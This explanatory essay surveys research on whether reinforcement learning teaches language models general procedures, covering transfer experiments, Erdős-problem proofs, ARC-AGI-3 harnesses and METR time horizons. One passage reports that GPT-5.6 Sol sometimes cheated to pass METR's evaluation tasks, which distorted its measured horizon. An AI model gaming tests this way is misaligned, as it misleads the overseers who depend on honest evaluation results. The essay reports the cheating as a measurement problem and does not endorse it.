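*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest change. Each problem lists the steps of an everyday job, how long each step takes and which steps must come before others. The task is to find the shortest possible total time. In one problem, about buying headphones, you find out what is available (15 minutes), then read reviews (15) and watch a video review (10), then add a pair to the cart (1) and pay (3). The reading and the video can overlap, so the answer is the length of the longest chain of steps, 15 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 34 minutes.

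The researchers rewrote each problem as a graph, which is a list of points and links, and as a Python function whose output the model had to work out from a given input. The same algorithm solves the original and both rewritten versions. The researchers trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,364 problems in one form, then tested them on 225 problems in every form.

Of the four training methods compared, GRPO worked best on problems in the form the model had practised. But practice on graphs or code did not reliably improve performance on written problems. For example, on the headphones problem, a model trained on graphs added up all five times and answered 44 minutes. A smaller experiment with mathematics problems had a similar result. A model trained on code versions solved 58.5% of new code versions but only 24% of written versions, while a model trained on written versions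 solved 40.5% of the written versions.

Lin and colleagues conclude that training often teaches surface patterns instead of procedures. Another possible explanation for the planning results is that the model has a general method for finding the longest path through a graph but doesn't apply it when a story about headphones poses the same problem. To use the method, it would first have to turn the story into a graph, and its training never rewarded that. The failure on stories therefore doesn't show how the model would do on a graph with a hundred points.

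A second experiment supports this explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.8% on the written test after forty training steps on written problems, and 69.8% after forty more. When the researchers instead trained it for forty steps on graphs and then forty on written problems, it scored 78.2%. Training on graphs could not replace training on written problems, but it made that training more effective, so the model must have carried something over. On a problem about mowing a lawn, which involved two chains of steps, the model trained only on written problems followed one chain and answered 75 minutes, while the model that had started with graphs compared both and found the correct answer, 85 minutes.

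Starting with code instead lowered the score to 38.2%. After forty steps the model solved only about a third of the code problems, so it had not learned the procedure well enough to carry it over.

A change of form also seems harder for the models than an increase in difficulty. Lin and colleagues report that training on easy problems alone can improve performance on harder ones in the same form, but that transfer between forms works better with a mixture of training data. They describe successful transfer as analogy, because models did better on problems whose structure closely matched one they had already learned. The evidence for that is thin. For the model that started with graphs, success correlated only slightly more with close matches (0.265) than with the number of roughly similar problems (0.245), and each figure is the best of several settings.

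### From mathematics to medicine, law and finance

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between subjects by comparing 18 publicly released models with the models they were trained from. They used 16 tests of mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in the others.

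Individual results varied widely around these averages, and eight of the 18 models got worse at their own subject. Some of the large changes probably come from how the models presented their answers. One model trained on mathematics and programming fell from 64% to 7% at judging whether a table supports a claim. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must usually have failed to give an answer that the checking program could read. Another model rose from 0.5% to 77% on a set of simple programming problems, but it had started from a model built for programming, which could surely write simple programs already.

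Released models also differ in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on R1's answers to reason, and used GRPO to train three copies of it, each on 40,000 problems from one area. The table shows each copy's accuracy on the knowledge-intensive tests.

| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on programming | Trained on knowledge problems |
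|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 66.8% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Hu and colleagues infer that gains transfer between subjects with similar reasoning patterns, such as mathematics and programming, but not to less structured ones. The model trained on mathematics did improve on six of the seven programming tests. But the large drops in score were all on the finance test, where the model trained on knowledge problems dropped furthest. A mismatch between mathematics and finance can't explain that model's drop, which looks more like a side effect of the training.

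Their measure of reasoning patterns doesn't explain the results well either. They had one model solve problems from every test and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. By this measure, the knowledge-intensive tests are about as similar to each other as mathematics is to programming, yet practice on knowledge problems did not help with those tests.

Other studies agree that the training subject matters, but some find more transfer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates statistical guarantees for models tested outside their training subject. The guarantee was better than the base model's in nine of twelve pairings of training and test subjects. Training on mathematics improved results in every other subject, but training on other subjects left results in mathematics unchanged or made them worse.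 *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds that transfer varies sharply with the training subject, and proposes choosing subjects partly by whether an update on one is likely to help with the others.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained only on mathematics generalised well to other subjects if they were trained by reinforcement learning, but not if they learned by imitating solutions. Imitation changed the models' internal states much more, especially on inputs that need no reasoning. Reinforcement learning may therefore transfer better partly because it leaves more of the model's existing knowledge intact.

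The starting model probably also contributed to the poor transfer in *Breaking Barriers*. The Qwen model already wrote long chains of thought, so the experiment couldn't show what a model gains by learning to do so. Hu and colleagues also trained an ordinary Llama model with three billion parameters on mathematics. Its accuracy in other subjects rose by 1.41 points on average, and on the MedQA medical questions it rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. The model can't have learned medicine from mathematics problems, but it may have started to reason about the options, or simply to give its answers in a readable form. However, its score on simple programming problems fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

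### Conversation, where no program can check the answer

A model trained on mathematics and one trained on conversation normally differ in both their prompts and their kind of reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a Qwen3 base model with four billion parameters on 5,000 prompts in each run. Some runs rewarded answers that matched a reference answer. In the others, a reward model trained on human preferences graded the whole response without a reference answer.

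| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Reference answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reference answer | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
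| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The AlpacaEval score is the share of responses that a judge model prefers to those of a fixed rival, adjusted for length.

The results give each forecast some support. Training on mathematics greatly improved a model's conversation, as Lambert would expect. But this improvement seems to be limited. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with reference answers, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Improving much beyond that required a reward that measured the quality of the whole response, which fits Epoch AI's emphasis on feedback.

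Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, with a difference of three problems out of 500 on MATH500. Training on 1,000 conversation prompts raised the score to 76.4%. Better formatting can't be the main reason for the improvement, because only 1.8% of the base model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20%.

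Training on conversation is very unlikely to have taught the model new methods for competition problems. It probably made the model better at using methods it had learned in pretraining, as the sharpening view would predict. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also have contributed, since a good one may recognise some correct reasoning. If so, the conversation run also rewarded correctness, though less directly.

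Part of the rise in the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9% may come from learning to answer a request at all, because the base model had never learned to act as an assistant. The scores also depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the model trained on mathematics scored only 8.9% and the one trained on conversation scored 21.9%, although their order stayed the same.

The training was also short, with 60 rounds and at most 3,072 tokens per response. A longer run on mathematics might teach mathematics that training on conversation can't. On AIME problems, the four-billion-parameter model scored 14.3% after training on mathematics and 11.7% after training on conversation, but an eight-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% after mathematics and 15.7% after conversation.

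### Procedures and habits

Yin and colleagues found wide transfer when training started from a raw base model, while Hu and colleagues found little when it started from a model that had already learned to reason. This is plausibly because training mostly improves generally useful habits at first, such as working step by step and checking results, and later mostly improves skills specific to the subject being trained. In one of Hu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 training steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the loss in other subjects grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

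*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a clearer example of a habit that transfers. Some models learned to prove theorems while choosing what to look up in a textbook, and others were given fixed passages. The first group also improved at some tasks outside mathematics that involve finding and applying information, while the second did worse than the base model on a test of searching through documents. Both groups had practised mathematics, so the difference came from how they had worked. The first group gained 4.5 points on questions that require specialist knowledge, but little or nothing on some other kinds.

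A model can improve in every subject by checking its work, without learning a new method for any of them. Gains across many subjects are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can find methods for hard problems. The mathematics gains that Pang and Wang saw after training a model to invert functions on strings of digits are weak evidence for the same reason.

If a model trained on graphs fails on planning stories, two more tests would help show whether it learned a general procedure that works only on graphs, or just heuristics. It could be tested on much larger graphs, and on long stories that somebody has translated into graphs. A model with the general procedure should solve both, while a model with only heuristics should fail on both.

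If transfer comes from habits, the gains should be similar whatever the training subject, and small in models that already have the habits. Instructing the base model to work in steps and check its answer should also reproduce much of the improvement. If a procedure carries over, the gains should appear mainly on problems with the same structure. Lin and colleagues' experiment could test this by adding a group of models that starts with a different graph task, such as counting links, before moving on to the stories. If that helped as much as finding longest paths did, the models would be carrying over something more general than the procedure, such as practice in keeping track of links.

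## What results from the strongest systems add

Most of the controlled studies trained models with fewer than ten billion parameters on a few thousand problems. Commercial developers train much larger models on many more problems, and those models might learn procedures that the small ones can't. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't say which test problems are *out of distribution*, meaning different from the training problems in some stated way. They also can't compare a commercial model before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which announces the company's strongest public model, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research together.

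Most of this stays hidden even when outsiders examine it closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

Results from these systems therefore can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. They can show whether models trained partly with it solve problems that nobody had solved before, and whether such models keep solving harder problems.

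### Problems with no known answer

A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered especially interesting and difficult. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They had one attempt per conjecture, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access.

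A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

One of Astra's two results concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of *n* whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Turán had proved that the number of these primes grows at least in proportion to log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least in proportion to √*n*.

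In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. One was a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He suspected that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, but Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

Each proof covers sets of every size, so these results are general in a way that a correct product of two numbers isn't. But the debate is about the method that produces the answers, which here is whatever Astra does to find proofs. That method worked on only a few of the problems. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. If those attempts are representative, the average success rate on the 56 is probably below about 1.7%.

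Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a system that solves an open problem can't have copied a complete solution, but it may have combined familiar techniques. Even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and everyone may have missed that change. Astra's four proofs about primes appear to contain three distinct arguments, all elementary, so several known approaches may have been close to working. Bloom considers another of the five solutions much harder to assess. It is about how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern, and mathematicians still have to work out how the proof relates to earlier research.

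The low scores may also understate the models' abilities, because the models had to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

The limit has moved since then. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. But a list of successes doesn't show how many problems a system attempted or how much each attempt cost. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test partly because the mathematician Terence Tao had complained that developers announce successes but not failures.

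None of this settles whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model already has. Only OpenAI could test that, by giving the same problems to Astra as it was before reinforcement learning. It would also be expensive. Astra's two solutions in the main test cost $218 and $247, so a thousand attempts at a single problem, the number Yue and colleagues allowed on their smaller test sets, would cost over $200,000.

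### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar problems in a different way. It consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, checked that people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results with two *harnesses*, the software that connects the model to the game:

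- With the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra scored 62.7%. The model can carry information forward only by writing notes.
- With the "provider adapter", Astra scored 99.9%. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

The model was the same in both cases, so the gap comes from what it could remember, not from what training had taught it. More reasoning did not make up for the difference in memory, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the standard harness. In July, OpenAI had found a similar effect from the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

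Astra could work out almost all of the games, but it scored only 62.7% because it did not always write down what it would need later. The score could easily have been mistaken for evidence that Astra lacked the skills for more than a third of the benchmark. Astra may have trained with OpenAI's memory features, which would make the standard harness unfamiliar to it. If so, this resembles the earlier finding that models often fail when a familiar problem appears in a new form.

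Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra's notes suggest that it used more than trial and error. They contained compact rules for how objects interact and exact sequences of planned moves, written in a shorthand it made up for each game. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it can build a working model of an unfamiliar game, which is a widely useful skill.

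This result is weaker evidence about the range over which that skill works. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals and a narrow format, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. OpenAI may also have trained the model on similar games. A more direct test would make one game steadily larger, as researchers did with the Tower of Hanoi, and check whether the rules in Astra's notes stay correct.

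### Whether longer tasks stopped yielding

In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, a sceptic predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would stall on problems past some length, because long problems need a kind of internal representation that training would never stumble on. METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure that can test this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains how it works:

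1. Human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their times provide a measure of each task's length.
2. A model attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success as tasks get longer.
3. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty, not of how long a model can work by itself.

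Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart 13 months later, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, an increase of at least four doublings. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is faster than the doubling every six months that one participant in the LessWrong thread had guessed for the length of training problems.

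The predicted stall has so far not appeared on tasks of this kind. The sceptic never said at what task length it would occur, so success at any particular length can't refute the prediction, but anyone who expected a limit of a few hours was wrong.

The exact figures are uncertain. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A correction described by METR (2026) lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the growth rate is much better established than the horizons themselves.

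Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above that range.

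Cheating is a bigger problem for the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated to pass METR's tasks. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

### Why length is only part of the difficulty

The time horizons also give a clue about why models fail. Suppose a model follows a sound method and makes fatal slips at a steady rate per hour of human work. If its chance of success is 50% on 12-hour tasks, then its chance on a task of *t* hours is

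$$P(t) = 2^{-t/12}$$

and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, according to METR's data as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also have shorter 80% horizons than this formula predicts, although all the estimates have wide margins of error.

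This means the models fail on some fairly short tasks and succeed on some very long ones. METR reports the same pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a constant chance of making an error at each step, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

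Something other than length must make certain tasks hard for a particular model. Those tasks may contain a kind of step that the model can't do, which was the more interesting part of the sceptic's argument. The growth in time horizons is evidence against a barrier at a certain length, but it doesn't show whether models are learning new kinds of step or getting better at combining familiar ones.

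### Why a moving limit doesn't prove generality

METR's chart of rising time horizons compares different models, and each new model usually has new training data. If a model trained on one-hour tasks and then solved 16-hour tasks, it would have gone far beyond its training range. If a later model trained on 16-hour tasks and solved those, it might have learned more heuristics that work over a wider range. Both cases would produce the same points on the chart.

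This matters because developers invest heavily in new training problems. An *environment* is a task together with the software in which a model attempts it and the program that scores the result. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimates that a developer could reasonably spend a billion dollars on environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each.

Redwood Research wrote this in response to the more optimistic argument that reinforcement learning had so far relied on poor environments, and that good ones would cause a sudden jump in ability. It replied that developers had been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already included the benefits. Further improvements would help to continue the trend but probably wouldn't push progress above it.

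If that is right, part of the growth in time horizons comes from people and AI systems writing more and better training problems. Models could still be learning general procedures, as the experiments with mixed difficulty suggest they sometimes do. But a model that already had a general method for long software tasks would need fewer new environments to keep improving. Developers could make the trend much more informative by publishing the lengths of both the longest tasks in training and the longest tasks the model can solve.

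The cost of attempts will also limit which problems developers can train models on directly. Redwood Research guessed that one long attempt at a hard programming task cost between 10 cents and a dollar in 2025. Many of Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems cost over $500 at public prices. A group of 16 such attempts would cost more than $8,000 and usually contain no success to learn from.

### How much comes from thinking for longer

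Another argument is that reinforcement learning mostly taught models to make good use of longer chains of thought. OpenAI published two charts of AIME scores when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. In one, using 100 times as much computing power to answer each question raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. On those figures, ten times as much training raises accuracy about as much as using three or four times as much computing power per question.

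If most of the gains come from longer thinking, they will become expensive, because a developer pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone uses the model. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about METR's January update, also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

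The argument provides less evidence about whether models have learned general procedures. General procedures such as long multiplication take more steps on larger problems, so a model that had learned one would benefit from more room to write, but so would a model that guesses and checks or one that lists every possibility.

One way to test the argument is to prevent the model from writing any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes such a test on 37 benchmarks and compares the results with GPT-5.5's.

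| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and averaged 19.5 percentage points higher. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, since Astra got a special instruction to answer immediately. Still, the gains are too large and widespread for longer chains of thought to be the only source of recent progress. They could come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a larger network, and the test can't separate these.

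The post estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The Astra estimate depends on a rather arbitrary assumption. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones with longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the estimate for tasks with short answers rises from 19 minutes to two and a half hours.

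Astra, one of the strongest models available, followed chains of up to ten lookups without error and without writing any steps. If it has a fixed number of layers, like an ordinary transformer, and if this task has the same structure as the two-chain task, there must be some length beyond which it can't do this reliably. Its perfect score up to ten lookups would then come from a method that isn't general. With a chain of thought, it could presumably follow much longer chains by writing down each step, so the same model may have both a limited shortcut and a general procedure for this problem.

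### Work that is hard to score

METR's time horizons mostly cover self-contained tasks with success criteria that a program can check. METR says that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work.

METR published a newer evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.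 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Whoever designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and no program can check that decision during training. The failure therefore fits the view that reinforcement learning improves what its rewards can measure. It doesn't show that the models lack general procedures for checkable problems. Adamczewski and Bloom make a related distinction in mathematics. Their benchmark tests whether a model can solve a given problem, but not whether it can find one worth solving.

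Data from everyday use also suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success. From June to October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, while real work is messier.

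This is a useful check on the benchmarks, but staff choose which tasks to give a model. If they hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat. To rule this out, a company could save a random sample of real tasks, keep the solutions out of later training, and have each new model attempt the same sample.
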